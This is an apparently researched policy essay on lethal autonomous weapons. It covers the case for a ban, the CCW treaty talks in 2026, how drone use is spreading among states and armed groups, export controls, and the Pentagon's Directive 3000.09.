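Supporters of prohibition think some autonomous weapons are too dangerous for anyone to hold, even a careful army with good safeguards. Most want states to outlaw weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to set rules for the rest. They have few objections to the guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship.

### Attacks without pilots

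Stuart Russell argues for a ban because autonomous weapons would let a small group launch very large attacks. A remotely piloted drone needs someone to fly it, so a group with 10,000 drones and 50 pilots can attack with only 50 at a time if each pilot flies one. Pilots who can fly several at once raise that limit but don't remove it. If the drones find their own targets, the group can launch all 10,000, provided it can get them within range and switch them on. It can then make larger attacks just by buying more drones.

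Russell worries most about autonomous weapons in large numbers. In 2022 he noted that companies already put on displays with more than 3,000 small drones under central control. He expected special-purpose chips to shrink a lethal autonomous weapon to a few centimetres across, small enough for a million to fit in a shipping container. Swarms could then cause tens of thousands of casualties, and eventually millions. He sees no obvious way to stop people from building a few autonomous weapons at home, but thinks these would be about as dangerous as a few piloted ones, except in assassinations, because a drone without a radio link has no signal for defenders to jam or trace.

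The argument applies to governments as well as terrorists, because a massacre, like a coup, would no longer need thousands of willing soldiers.

### Barriers to a mass-casualty swarm

Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, in a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, doubt that swarms will soon be able to kill on the largest scale, which they define as at least a million deaths across several regions of the world within a few years.

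Maas and colleagues examine an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who supposes that a small killer drone might cost $100. If half of the drones fail, 100,000 casualties require 200,000 drones, which cost $20 million. Doubling this to pay for delivery gives $40 million. The chapter cites estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a single North Korean nuclear warhead. Maas and colleagues conclude that swarms might be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so. The cost is therefore not much of a barrier, especially for a government that can afford a swarm but has no plutonium for a nuclear weapon.

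The chapter's evidence on supply is now badly out of date. It cites a 2019 forecast that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Ukrainian officials say their country alone made more than two million drones in 2024. Most of those needed a pilot, but the figure shows how quickly factories can expand when a government is desperate. The chapter allows for such growth, noting that in 2020 the US Navy was already discussing attacks by up to a million drones.

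The difficulty of delivering the drones is a better reason for doubt. A drone a few centimetres across has little room for a battery, a processor or explosives, so it may be useful for little more than reconnaissance. Larger drones can carry a lethal charge over a useful distance, but a million of them won't fit in one shipping container. The attacker would have to charge them, arm them and move them close to several cities without the police noticing. A bigger warhead would let each drone kill more people, but the attacker would need far more explosives.

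Russell and his critics disagree less than they first appear to. The chapter accepts that swarms could one day inflict mass casualties on a city, and cites the analyst Zachary Kallenborn's view that they could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. It also leaves open the possibility that drones could carry chemical or biological agents or be used for genocide. A weapon doesn't have to kill a million people to be worth banning. States banned poison gas after it killed roughly 90,000 people in the First World War.

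### What the ban would cover

In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, jointly call for a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates others. The ICRC's more specific proposal would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans directly, and restrict the others, A News reports.

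The ICRC uses "unpredictable" for autonomous weapons whose effects the user can't adequately understand or foresee. This is a narrower category than weapons whose user doesn't know exactly what they will hit, which includes all autonomous weapons. The Harpy's user at least knows that it will attack radars. A drone that kept revising its target profile after launch would be much less predictable, because no test beforehand could show its commander what it would treat as a target three days later.

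The ban on targeting people rests on a legal argument and a moral one. A tank usually remains a lawful target until it is destroyed or abandoned, but a soldier stops being one once he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, and a farmer may carry a rifle without being a soldier. A target profile based on shapes and heat is a poor way to detect such differences. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, makes the moral argument when he calls the targeting of humans by machines "a moral line that must not be crossed" (quoted by Blanchard in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*). If machines became better than soldiers at recognising a surrender, the legal argument might no longer hold, but his objection would.

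For the weapons that remain, the ICRC (2026) proposes limiting targets to military objectives "by nature", such as warships, tanks and radars. The law also lets armies attack civilian objects that an enemy is using for military purposes, such as a lorry full of shells, but someone has to judge how the enemy is using them. Under the ICRC's rule, a machine could not make that judgement alone. The rule would allow an interceptor that hunts attack drones, but not the Russian drone that reportedly picked out propane tanks at a petrol station.

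The proposal's weak point is that an army could turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one by loading a new target profile, much as an owner could convert an interceptor. As a partial remedy, Russell suggests building remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that making them autonomous would require changing the hardware as well as the software. This can't work for a weapon that is meant to fire by itself.

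### The American and Russian objection

Russia and the United States say that existing law is enough. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records Russia's delegate saying that humanitarian law already applies fully to weapons that use AI. He said that he saw no convincing argument for further limits, that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and that each state should decide for itself how humans control them.

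The United States set out the humanitarian argument against a ban in a working paper for the CCW expert group in 2018. If a rocket launcher were hidden at the edge of a village, an artillery battery might shell the whole area, while an autonomous weapon that recognises the launcher could destroy it with one small warhead, or disarm itself if it found nothing. The law forbids indiscriminate attacks with either weapon, and banning the more accurate one might leave the village worse off. India raised a related concern at the September meeting, saying that states should avoid stigmatising new technology or impeding legitimate research.

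This is a good argument against banning all autonomous weapons, but the ICRC's proposal would still allow the weapon that hunts rocket launchers. The objection is stronger against the proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A machine doesn't get frightened or want revenge, and it might one day spot a white flag sooner than an exhausted conscript would. If it did, people who oppose such weapons only because they are inaccurate would no longer have a reason to oppose them.

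The claim that existing law suffices is harder to defend. States agree that the law applies to these weapons but not on what it requires, and even the American delegate listed the application of existing rules as a subject that needs more work. Humanitarian law also mostly covers how people fight. It has few rules on how many autonomous drones a company may make or whom it may sell them to, and Russell's argument is about this production and sale.

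### The record so far

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In 2023 they told their expert group to agree on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the group could write rules without saying whether they would be legally binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. The chairman, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that the agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that humanitarian law applies, require control and human judgement, and cover ways to reduce risk and responsibility for what the weapons do.

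The agreed description depends on what a weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. According to a United Nations transcript, In den Bosch said this on the group's last day and added that the group had considered but not adopted definitions based on a weapon's purpose. A manufacturer therefore can't escape the rules by saying that its weapon normally runs with a human in the loop. The description appears to exclude weapons that attack a particular formation chosen by personnel, but include those that look for any target of a given type.

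Much else is missing from the final report. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to exercise human judgement. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS had asked states to review significant modifications to a weapon, but France listed legal reviews of modified weapons among the elements missing from the final report, and the United States said the group had run out of time on the question. For now, the agreed elements do little about manufacturers who change a weapon with an update. The draft going into the last session did not include the ICRC's ban on targeting people either, since the ICRC was still proposing to add it. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations.

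Support for a treaty is nonetheless broad. By August, more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW members, were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, the First Committee, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The five states that voted against it were the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Such resolutions aren't binding, and a majority isn't enough to make a decision in the CCW, where any member can block one.

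The CCW's Review Conference showed the effect of that rule. It ended early on Saturday, November 21, after an all-night session. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly, and that Russia's procedural objections had forced several formal meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week. According to Yeni Şafak, the conference agreed to "develop" an instrument because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The expert group now has two years to develop it and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

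Campaigners called the mandate watered down, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said the way to a binding treaty was "still open". Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, had argued before the conference that states have options other than a binding ban or nothing, because even a political declaration can influence what armies do. This is probably true of armies that want to look lawful, but a declaration gives very little protection against a government that is losing a war, and none against a cartel.

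### What a treaty could do about private holders

A treaty between states can restrict private holders only through the domestic measures that governments agree to take. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty is one model. It too followed disappointing talks in the CCW, whose members tightened their rules on anti-personnel mines in 1996 but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing governments to write a separate treaty, and 122 of them signed it a little over a year later. Members may not make, keep for use or transfer these mines, and must use their criminal law against anyone on their territory who does.

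The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but the legal trade in these mines almost disappeared. Armed groups in countries such as Colombia and Myanmar continued to make their own. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia and feel threatened by it, left the treaty in the winter of 2025–26. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could also negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, but could expect the same difficulties.

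The CCW already has transfer rules that a new protocol could copy. Its 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids members to transfer them to any state or "non-State entity". Its 1996 rules on mines allow transfers only to states and their authorised agencies. Either rule would bar governments from supplying militias with prohibited autonomous weapons, though governments would still need working export controls to stop private sellers.

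Chemical weapons are a closer comparison for drones, because many of their ingredients have civilian uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 lets people hold toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes, in types and quantities that fit those purposes. Members must make private violations a crime, and chemical companies must declare certain activities and accept inspections. In Japan, the religious sect Aum Shinrikyo built a factory to make the nerve agent sarin, and in March 1995 it killed more than a dozen people in a sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. Japan passed a specific law against making sarin only the following month.

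A rule requiring people to justify owning large numbers of drones would suit Russell's argument well. It would apply to someone who stores 5,000 camera drones without a business that needs them, but not to a farmer with five. Russell himself proposes that manufacturers check who their customers are, limit where drones can fly and fit them with hardware kill switches. Intelligence services would look for people who buy parts in bulk or set up assembly lines.

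The comparison with chemical weapons fails for ingredients, because few people have an innocent reason to buy the main precursors of sarin, while most buyers of drone parts and software are harmless. Lawmakers would have to define the offence carefully, including whether it covers an angry individual with a single converted drone. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), federal prosecutors had used the American chemical weapons law against a woman who put irritant chemicals on her rival's door handle, and the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such an ordinary crime.

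Russell thinks the major powers should support a treaty because it would stop arms manufacturers from supplying terrorists. But the major powers could pursue that aim without giving up their own weapons. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every state to make it illegal for non-state groups to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on large autonomous swarms would bind all states at once, and the United States and Russia could vote for it while keeping their own swarms.

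## How far autonomous weapons have spread

How far autonomous weapons have spread depends on the kind of weapon. Stealthy uncrewed bombers and camera drones could both become autonomous weapons by the ICRC's definition. The richest states can probably keep the bombers to themselves for years, but almost anyone can buy a camera drone and download a program that recognises vehicles.

### Three classes of autonomous weapon

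Paul O'Neill and two colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, sort autonomous weapons into three classes in *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024). A "minimum viable product" is a homemade weapon that only just works, built from commercial parts and freely available software. A "military off-the-shelf" weapon comes ready to use from an arms manufacturer. "Boutique" weapons cost billions of dollars to develop and serve narrow purposes, such as penetrating an enemy's air defences.

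| Class | Who can obtain it | Likelihood of spread | Harm it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | Individuals, non-state armed groups, weak armies | Very high | Low for a single weapon, greater in large numbers |
| Military off the shelf | States with enough money, larger armed groups | High | Greater, especially in large numbers |
| Boutique | A few of the richest states | Low for now | Greatest, because some could threaten nuclear forces |

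These ratings rest on what O'Neill and his colleagues call adoption advantage. A weapon spreads when it gives its user something that existing weapons don't. Russian artillery in Ukraine has hit targets within five minutes of a drone finding them. That time depends on how fast the crew can load and aim and how long the shell is in the air. Automating the whole process would gain a modern army little speed. A rebel group that has no artillery and faces an enemy that jams its radio links has more reason to want a crude drone that finds its own target.

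A fair number of states already have off-the-shelf autonomous weapons. RUSI lists Azerbaijan, China, India, Israel, South Korea and Turkey as users of the radar-hunting Harpy. A Chinese company reportedly sold the United Arab Emirates a small helicopter drone that can form swarms and identify targets. RUSI worries most about Iran, because Iran wants autonomous weapons early and has long armed allied groups such as the Houthis in Yemen. Some exporters require a human to approve each strike, but a skilled buyer might override that step or build a cruder copy without it.

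*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) lists 26 examples of AI-enabled military systems from nine countries, including Estonia and India. Several only advise commanders, so they aren't autonomous weapons. No non-state armed group made any of them.

The classes have probably moved closer together since RUSI finished its literature review in April 2023. A feature that only an arms manufacturer could offer then may now come with a commercial circuit board. Homemade weapons still seem to spread most easily, though, and a single boutique weapon still seems able to do far more than a homemade one to upset relations between nuclear powers.

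The Geneva Academy, a Swiss centre for humanitarian law and human rights, criticises discussion of proliferation for focusing on terrorists and neglecting how states and others might use autonomous weapons against civil society. A government that buys such a weapon for its border could also use it against protesters or an opposition newspaper, and most export rules would treat that government as a legitimate customer. "Others" could include landowners, mining companies or contractors like those who fly armed drones for Haiti's government.

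Figures on violence in general support this criticism. Armed Conflict Location & Event Data (ACLED) is a monitoring group that records attacks from news reports and local sources. Its *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) reports that state forces committed 35% of the world's recorded violence against civilians in 2025, up from 20% in 2020. These figures cover every kind of weapon, so they don't show how states use autonomous ones, but they suggest that a count of armed groups with drones leaves out a large part of the danger.

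### Drones in the hands of armed groups

The best data on non-state armed groups cover drones of all kinds. Nearly all of these drones appear to be remotely piloted, so they aren't autonomous weapons, but the data can show how quickly such groups adopt a new technology.

ACLED counts 469 non-state armed groups that used drones in at least one attack during the five years to 2025, including 58 that first did so in 2025. The total includes gangs and cartels as well as insurgents, and a group that attacked once counts the same as one that attacks every week. Non-state groups operated drones in at least 17 countries in 2025, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria.

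The attacks are much more concentrated than that list suggests. Horsey, Ellis and colleagues' *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (2025) places more than 90% of them in the Middle East and North Africa. Drone use is spreading quickly further south, though from a low base. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa’s Armed Conflicts* named nine African countries where armed groups had used military drones by April 2025. A later Czech television report, ČT24's *Užívání dronů se šíří napříč bojišti*, gives 17, although the two sources may define a military drone differently.

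The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, has the most detailed record. In an early attack by JNIM, al-Qaeda's affiliate there, a drone dropped two bombs on a rival militia in September 2023, but neither exploded, according to Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones*. La Nouvelle Tribune's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026) cites ACLED data that show fewer than ten JNIM drone strikes in 2024 and about 80 in 2025. By mid-November 2026 the total since 2023 had reached 187, or 235 including attacks by the Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a Tuareg separatist group in northern Mali.

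Counts of attacks in the same fighting differ. Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) had documented 245 strikes in the Sahel and around Lake Chad by July, but their count also covers two Islamic State affiliates. The gap is wider in Colombia, where ACLED counted 1 attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the defence ministry recorded none, 61 and 333 (The Guardian, *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount*, 2026). Both series rise steeply, so the upward trend is much more certain than the number of attacks.

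How many people a group's drones kill depends heavily on what kind of drones it has and who supplies them. In Mexico, criminal groups carried out 221 armed drone attacks between 2021 and 2025, only 27 of which were fatal, killing 77 people in total, according to figures from NCITE, a US counterterrorism research centre, in Small Wars Journal (2026). In Sudan, drones killed at least 2,670 people in 2025 alone, according to The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). That toll includes combatants and covers strikes by both the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary force fighting it.

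Sudan's army gets its drones from Turkey, Russia, Iran and Egypt, and the RSF gets its drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates. These two foreign-supplied forces killed about 35 times as many people in one year as Mexico's criminal groups did in five. Some of that difference would exist regardless of foreign supply, because Sudan is in a full-scale war. Still, efforts to reduce deaths should probably focus more on suppliers than on the number 469.

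Infobae's *Drones del narco atacaron en 17 estados de México* (2026), drawing on ACLED, reports that Colombian groups have mainly attacked the security forces, while Mexican cartels have mainly attacked communities in disputed territory. Autonomous weapons wouldn't need to be accurate to help a group drive people out of a village.

### How thin the evidence for autonomy is

There is very little evidence that any non-state armed group has used an autonomous weapon. In the best-known claim, a UN panel reported in 2021 that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya on its own. Specialists dispute the details, and O'Neill and his colleagues think it unclear how much autonomy the Kargu has. Even if the panel was right, the drone belonged to forces fighting for Libya's internationally recognised government.

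News reports can make piloted drones sound autonomous. Corey-Boulet and colleagues describe a quadcopter in Mali that "locks on to a Russian military vehicle" and dives at it, but they trace the insurgents' methods to the remotely piloted drones of Ukraine. The word "swarm" can also mislead, because a group with enough pilots can launch a large attack without any autonomy. Lyammouri and Milnes report a swarm of 25 drones used by a non-state group, and RUSI repeats a claim that Islamic State sent 70 armed drones against Iraqi forces almost simultaneously in December 2016.

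In an August 2026 report on three jihadist groups in Africa, UN sanctions monitors found modified commercial drones and rudimentary methods but no swarm attacks, according to La Región's *El yihadismo bate récords de víctimas en África con drones* (2026). JNIM had the most developed drone force of the three, including some drones it had captured from government troops.

There are hints of change. *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, which Dutch Caribbean News republished from Al Jazeera, cites Lyammouri's view that AI tools that work offline can help drones in the Sahel avoid detection and jamming. This is one analyst's view, and the tools could be software that keeps a drone on course after it loses its signal, which is far less than choosing a target. The newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat (2026) mentions a July study that reported that militants in Nigeria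 regularly used AI in their work, from battlefield strategy to explosives, but using a chatbot to plan an attack doesn't make the weapons autonomous.

The lack of evidence doesn't prove that nobody has done it, because from the ground, a drone that picks its own target in the last seconds looks much like one with a pilot. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* notes that even Russian loitering munitions in Ukraine may have an autonomous mode that their operators never use. Investigators had to study wreckage before they could suggest that the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia had picked its own target, and few people do such work in northern Mali.

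Evidence may also be lacking simply because these groups haven't needed autonomy. In June 2025 the FLA hit a convoy of Malian and Russian vehicles with piloted drones that trail a fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the pilot's commands without radio, so the FLA got one of the main benefits of autonomy, resistance to jamming, while keeping its pilots. According to a *Foreign Affairs* article, such drones had first appeared in Ukraine little more than a year earlier. If autonomous drones become as cheap and reliable as cable drones, a reasonable guess is that they would reach the Sahel a year or two after Ukraine.

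### What still limits a small group

The four main obstacles are explosives, reliable recognition of targets, training and production in quantity. AI weakens some of them much more than others.

Software makes the least difference to explosives. It can give a group advice, but the group still needs the materials, which police can watch for more easily than cameras and motors. JNIM's two failed bombs in 2023 suggest that explosives are still an obstacle, though the rise in attacks since then shows that a determined group can get past it.

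Basic image recognition has become much easier. RUSI mentions hobbyists who made cat flaps that stay locked when the cat is carrying prey, one of whom learned to program to do it. Reliable recognition in war is harder. RUSI thinks small states and armed groups probably can't collect enough training images to cover every kind of target a weapon might meet, except in the simplest settings. Smoke and camouflage can also defeat a camera.

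A fairly accurate program may still make a bad weapon when most of the vehicles it classifies are civilian. Suppose 100 vehicles use a road and two of them are military. A program correctly flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. On average it will flag 2 × 0.95 = 1.9 military vehicles and 98 × 0.02 = 1.96 civilian ones. About half of the vehicles it flags are civilian, even though it classifies about 98% of all vehicles correctly.

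An autonomous weapon that recognises targets poorly is nearly useless to rebels who want to defeat an army and keep local support, but it might suit a cartel that wants to frighten everyone off the road. Poor recognition therefore restrains the groups that care whom they hit, which are probably less dangerous than those that don't. AI firms and researchers will keep improving recognition for commercial reasons, which helps the more careful groups most.

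Training has been a serious obstacle so far. The FLA's spokesman told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that Ukrainians gave its members a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and the group's drone team first used attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine denies supporting armed groups in the Sahel. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the skill a group shows in a strike takes months to years of preparation. Islamic State sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach its affiliates in the Sahel, according to UN experts.

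Autonomy should reduce the skill a pilot needs, especially for the final approach to a target. But it also requires people who can adapt and test software, and a group that skips the testing will waste drones or hit its own side. Later groups can avoid most of this work if someone else has done it and shared the result. The need for skill is the obstacle that AI seems most likely to reduce.

The other lasting obstacle is mass production. La Región reports that Islamic State's West Africa Province acquired about 35 commercial drones in February 2026, a tiny number compared with Ukraine's yearly output. RUSI doubts that a non-state group could buy and prepare a very large number without leaving traces that authorities could find.

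Russell's warning about attacks without pilots applies mainly to groups that have more drones than their pilots can fly. A group with 35 drones can probably find enough pilots. The warning is more pressing for an organisation with a factory or a generous foreign sponsor. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* finds that the drones a group acquires seem to depend on its members' technical knowledge and on two factors that have nothing to do with AI, outside support and the territory the group controls.

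### What export controls can reach

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary agreement that began in 1987 and now has 35 member governments. Its strictest rules cover missiles and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. Members agree to a "strong presumption" against exporting these. They have more freedom to export drones that have the same range but carry less. The rules apply equally to remotely piloted drones and to autonomous drones, which select their own targets.

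The United States has loosened its reading of these rules twice. In 2020 it decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they belonged in the less restricted category. In September 2025 the State Department said it would review exports of large military drones much as it reviews sales of piloted fighter aircraft. The change makes it easier for friendly governments to buy aircraft such as the MQ-9 Reaper.

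Supporters of the change have a reasonable case. Gulf states that couldn't buy American armed drones bought armed drones from China instead, which isn't a member of the regime. When Washington refused a sale, American companies lost the business and the government lost a say in how the buyer used the weapon. Critics object that large drones and cruise missiles use similar technology, so if one member can decide that the restrictions no longer apply to its best-selling product, Russia or another member may do the same with missiles.

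That argument has little to do with armed groups. The small attack drones common in Ukraine are far below any threshold in the regime. The regime can slow the spread of some boutique weapons and of the largest off-the-shelf ones, though the new American policy weakens it there. The regime also does little to stop governments from acquiring mid-sized drones. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger have acquired armed drones from Turkey, a member of the regime.

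The 42 member states of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of conventional arms and of civilian goods with military uses, and each state then decides for itself what to license. The lists can cover finished loitering munitions, good thermal cameras and some longer-flying civilian drones. Many consumer drones aren't covered because they can't fly for long enough.

Its membership is a bigger problem. China and Iran aren't members. Russia is a member and can block additions to the lists that would hurt its own supply, because members change the lists by consensus. The countries that want controls can adopt the same rules without Russia, and several have begun to do this for other technologies, but a buyer can then go to a country that hasn't adopted them.

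China's own export rules might matter more than either agreement, because Chinese companies dominate the consumer drone market. Since September 2023 China has forbidden exports of civilian drones for military use. The rule hasn't kept Chinese drones out of the Sahel, where the UN monitors found that JNIM relies especially on the Mavic 3, made by the Chinese company DJI. A manufacturer can easily lose track of a drone after two resales, even if it knows the first buyer.

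The trade in drones is hard to separate from lawful business. Taiwo Adebayo of the Institute for Security Studies spoke to 17 people, including former fighters, about Islamic State's West African branch. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, he found supply networks running through Lagos, Kano and Dubai that often overlapped with legitimate trade. Breaking up such a network takes police and financial investigators, whose work an export list cannot replace.

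The National Interest argues that the United States should set its policy weapon by weapon, according to military value, effects on rivalry between states and ease of acquisition. This is sensible because it directs effort to weapons that are both dangerous and still hard to get. The government would work hard to stop the sale of a working swarm system and put little effort into restricting individual camera drones.

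### Small computers and published software

An autonomous drone has to process its camera images on board, so governments could try to control the small computers that do this. O'Neill and his colleagues note that a Russian Lancet munition captured by Ukrainians contained an Nvidia board that companies use for video analysis. Russia obtained the board despite Western sanctions. It is uncertain whether the Lancet uses the board to select targets, since published footage mostly shows a person guiding the weapon.

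These computers also go into factory cameras, farm machines and delivery robots. The strictest American chip controls and the plan by Hendrycks and colleagues both target much more powerful data-centre chips. Extending similar checks to every small board would burden thousands of ordinary businesses, and a drone maker could still use a phone processor instead.

Controls on small computers hinder large users more than small ones. An army that wants 50,000 autonomous drones a year needs a steady supply of identical boards, which sanctions can make slower and more expensive to obtain, but an armed group that wants 50 drones can buy the boards in shops. Controls could therefore slow a state's mass production or a group's attempt to build thousands of drones, but they would hardly affect the weapon that RUSI considers most likely to spread.

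Limits on published software affect even less of what already exists. People have downloaded general recognition programs millions of times, and no government can recall those copies. The Wassenaar lists also exempt software and technology already in the public domain. Simmons-Edler and colleagues still expect governments to follow their controls on AI hardware with controls on software and algorithms. They worry that officials who don't understand the technology will restrict publication and researchers' travel, seriously harming civilian science.

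A narrower limit would make more sense, covering only models trained on thousands of pictures of one army's vehicles and tested software that coordinates large swarms. Programs that recognise cats and lorries are public for good, but armies and their suppliers hold most of this specialised software and can guard it as a military secret. The limit would deny small groups the part that RUSI thinks they find hardest to produce. It depends on good security, because a single leak would let anyone copy the files, and both sides in Ukraine have many chances to capture each other's equipment.

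### Domestic bans on private armed drones

Most of the measures above apply at a border, but a country can also forbid private people to arm drones. In 2015 a Connecticut teenager posted a video of a drone firing a handgun in the woods, and local police said he didn't seem to have broken any law. Since 2018 US federal law has forbidden anyone to operate a drone with a dangerous weapon attached unless the aviation regulator authorises it. Violators face a civil penalty of up to $25,000. In the European Union, the rules for ordinary low-risk flights forbid using a drone to carry dangerous goods or drop anything.

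These rules restrict weapons on private drones but leave the drones themselves legal, so farmers and film crews can still fly them. They apply whether or not a person is steering the armed drone. The American rule, however, applies only once an armed drone takes off, which leaves little time to stop a planned attack, though storing armed drones may break other laws on guns or explosives.

Stricter controls on the drones themselves have had mixed results. Nigeria tightly limits imports of civilian drones, but militants used several armed drones to attack an army base in Borno state in January 2026. Such groups bring drones across porous borders through smuggling networks, according to Malik Samuel, a researcher cited by La Nouvelle Tribune. In November 2026 Burkina Faso announced that it had seized 181 smuggled drones, along with military and satellite equipment, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. Officials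 said that some were models for filming, farming and surveying that could also serve as weapons. That many drones could supply a group like Islamic State's West African branch several times over, but the number that got through cannot be inferred from the seizure.

O'Neill and his colleagues conclude that regulating access to the simplest autonomous weapons is "likely to be impossible", because the knowledge and parts have spread too widely. But they recommend criminal laws against using and selling these weapons. A ban still gives police a reason to intervene when they find a workshop, and it lets a court punish an owner whose drone hasn't yet hurt anyone.

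A ban also stops companies from selling armed drones openly to the public, so anyone who wants one has to build it or find a criminal supplier. Some people will, but most jealous neighbours or angry employees won't have the patience. Without a ban, a homeowner or security firm could buy a tested weapon with a warranty and regular updates, and the gap between RUSI's homemade and off-the-shelf classes would close for private buyers.

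## Whether safeguards hold in state hands

Banning private armed drones leaves them in government hands, so a ban makes people safer only if governments handle them better than private owners would. The case for concentration depends on this. The United States publishes its rules in more detail than most countries, so its safeguards are easier to check.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The latest published version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), requires legal review, testing, senior approval, operator training and a way to shut the weapon down.

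Lawyers review a new weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it. They check it against American law, treaties and the law of war. But they review only the type of weapon and its intended use, so a weapon that passes can still be used in an unlawful attack.

Engineers test the hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries countermeasures. They test again after later changes to check that the safety features still work. Under the directive, the risk of unintended attacks must be reduced to "acceptable levels" rather than to the lowest possible level, which only a weapon that never fired could reach. The directive doesn't define "acceptable levels" with a number.

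Testing can't prove much about rare failures. If a weapon fails with probability p each time, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So 3,000 clean trials show, with 95% confidence, only that the weapon fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. An army that launched 300,000 of them could still see about 300 failures. A simulator can run far more trials, but only of situations that its programmers thought of.

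Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times. An update that substantially changes a weapon's algorithms or targets needs fresh approval. However, the under secretaries are political appointees who answer to the same Secretary, so their approvals aren't fully independent. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks don't need senior approval, provided they target objects and not people.

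The directive requires each service to certify that operators understand what the weapon can and can't do. The controls must show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs, and how to switch functions on and off. If the weapon can't finish an attack within the intended time and area, it must break off or request the operator's input. The directive doesn't require a constant radio link, so shutting down a weapon that is out of contact may depend on a timer or boundary in its own software, and that software could be what has failed.

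The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but doesn't require a human operator in the loop. An officer can exercise that judgement when launching a weapon that then picks its own targets. A defence official nonetheless told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

The directive also leaves out mines and autonomous cyber tools. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that the directive applies only to the Department of Defense and not to the CIA, which has played an active part in American drone strikes.

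### Pressure to move faster

The AI strategy that Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 did not rewrite Directive 3000.09, and in March the Congressional Research Service (2026) still gave January 2023 as the date of the directive's latest update. The strategy pushed officials to use AI more quickly. According to Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, it told them to eliminate "bureaucratic barriers" and planned to use AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. It also created a board that can waive internal requirements, of which Directive 3000.09 is one, unless a statute imposes them. It called for AI contracts to permit any lawful use, the demand behind the Anthropic dispute.

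President Trump then ordered a new version of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, gave the department 90 days to update it and required annual reviews afterwards. The update was still pending in late July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a replacement, so the 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules in force.

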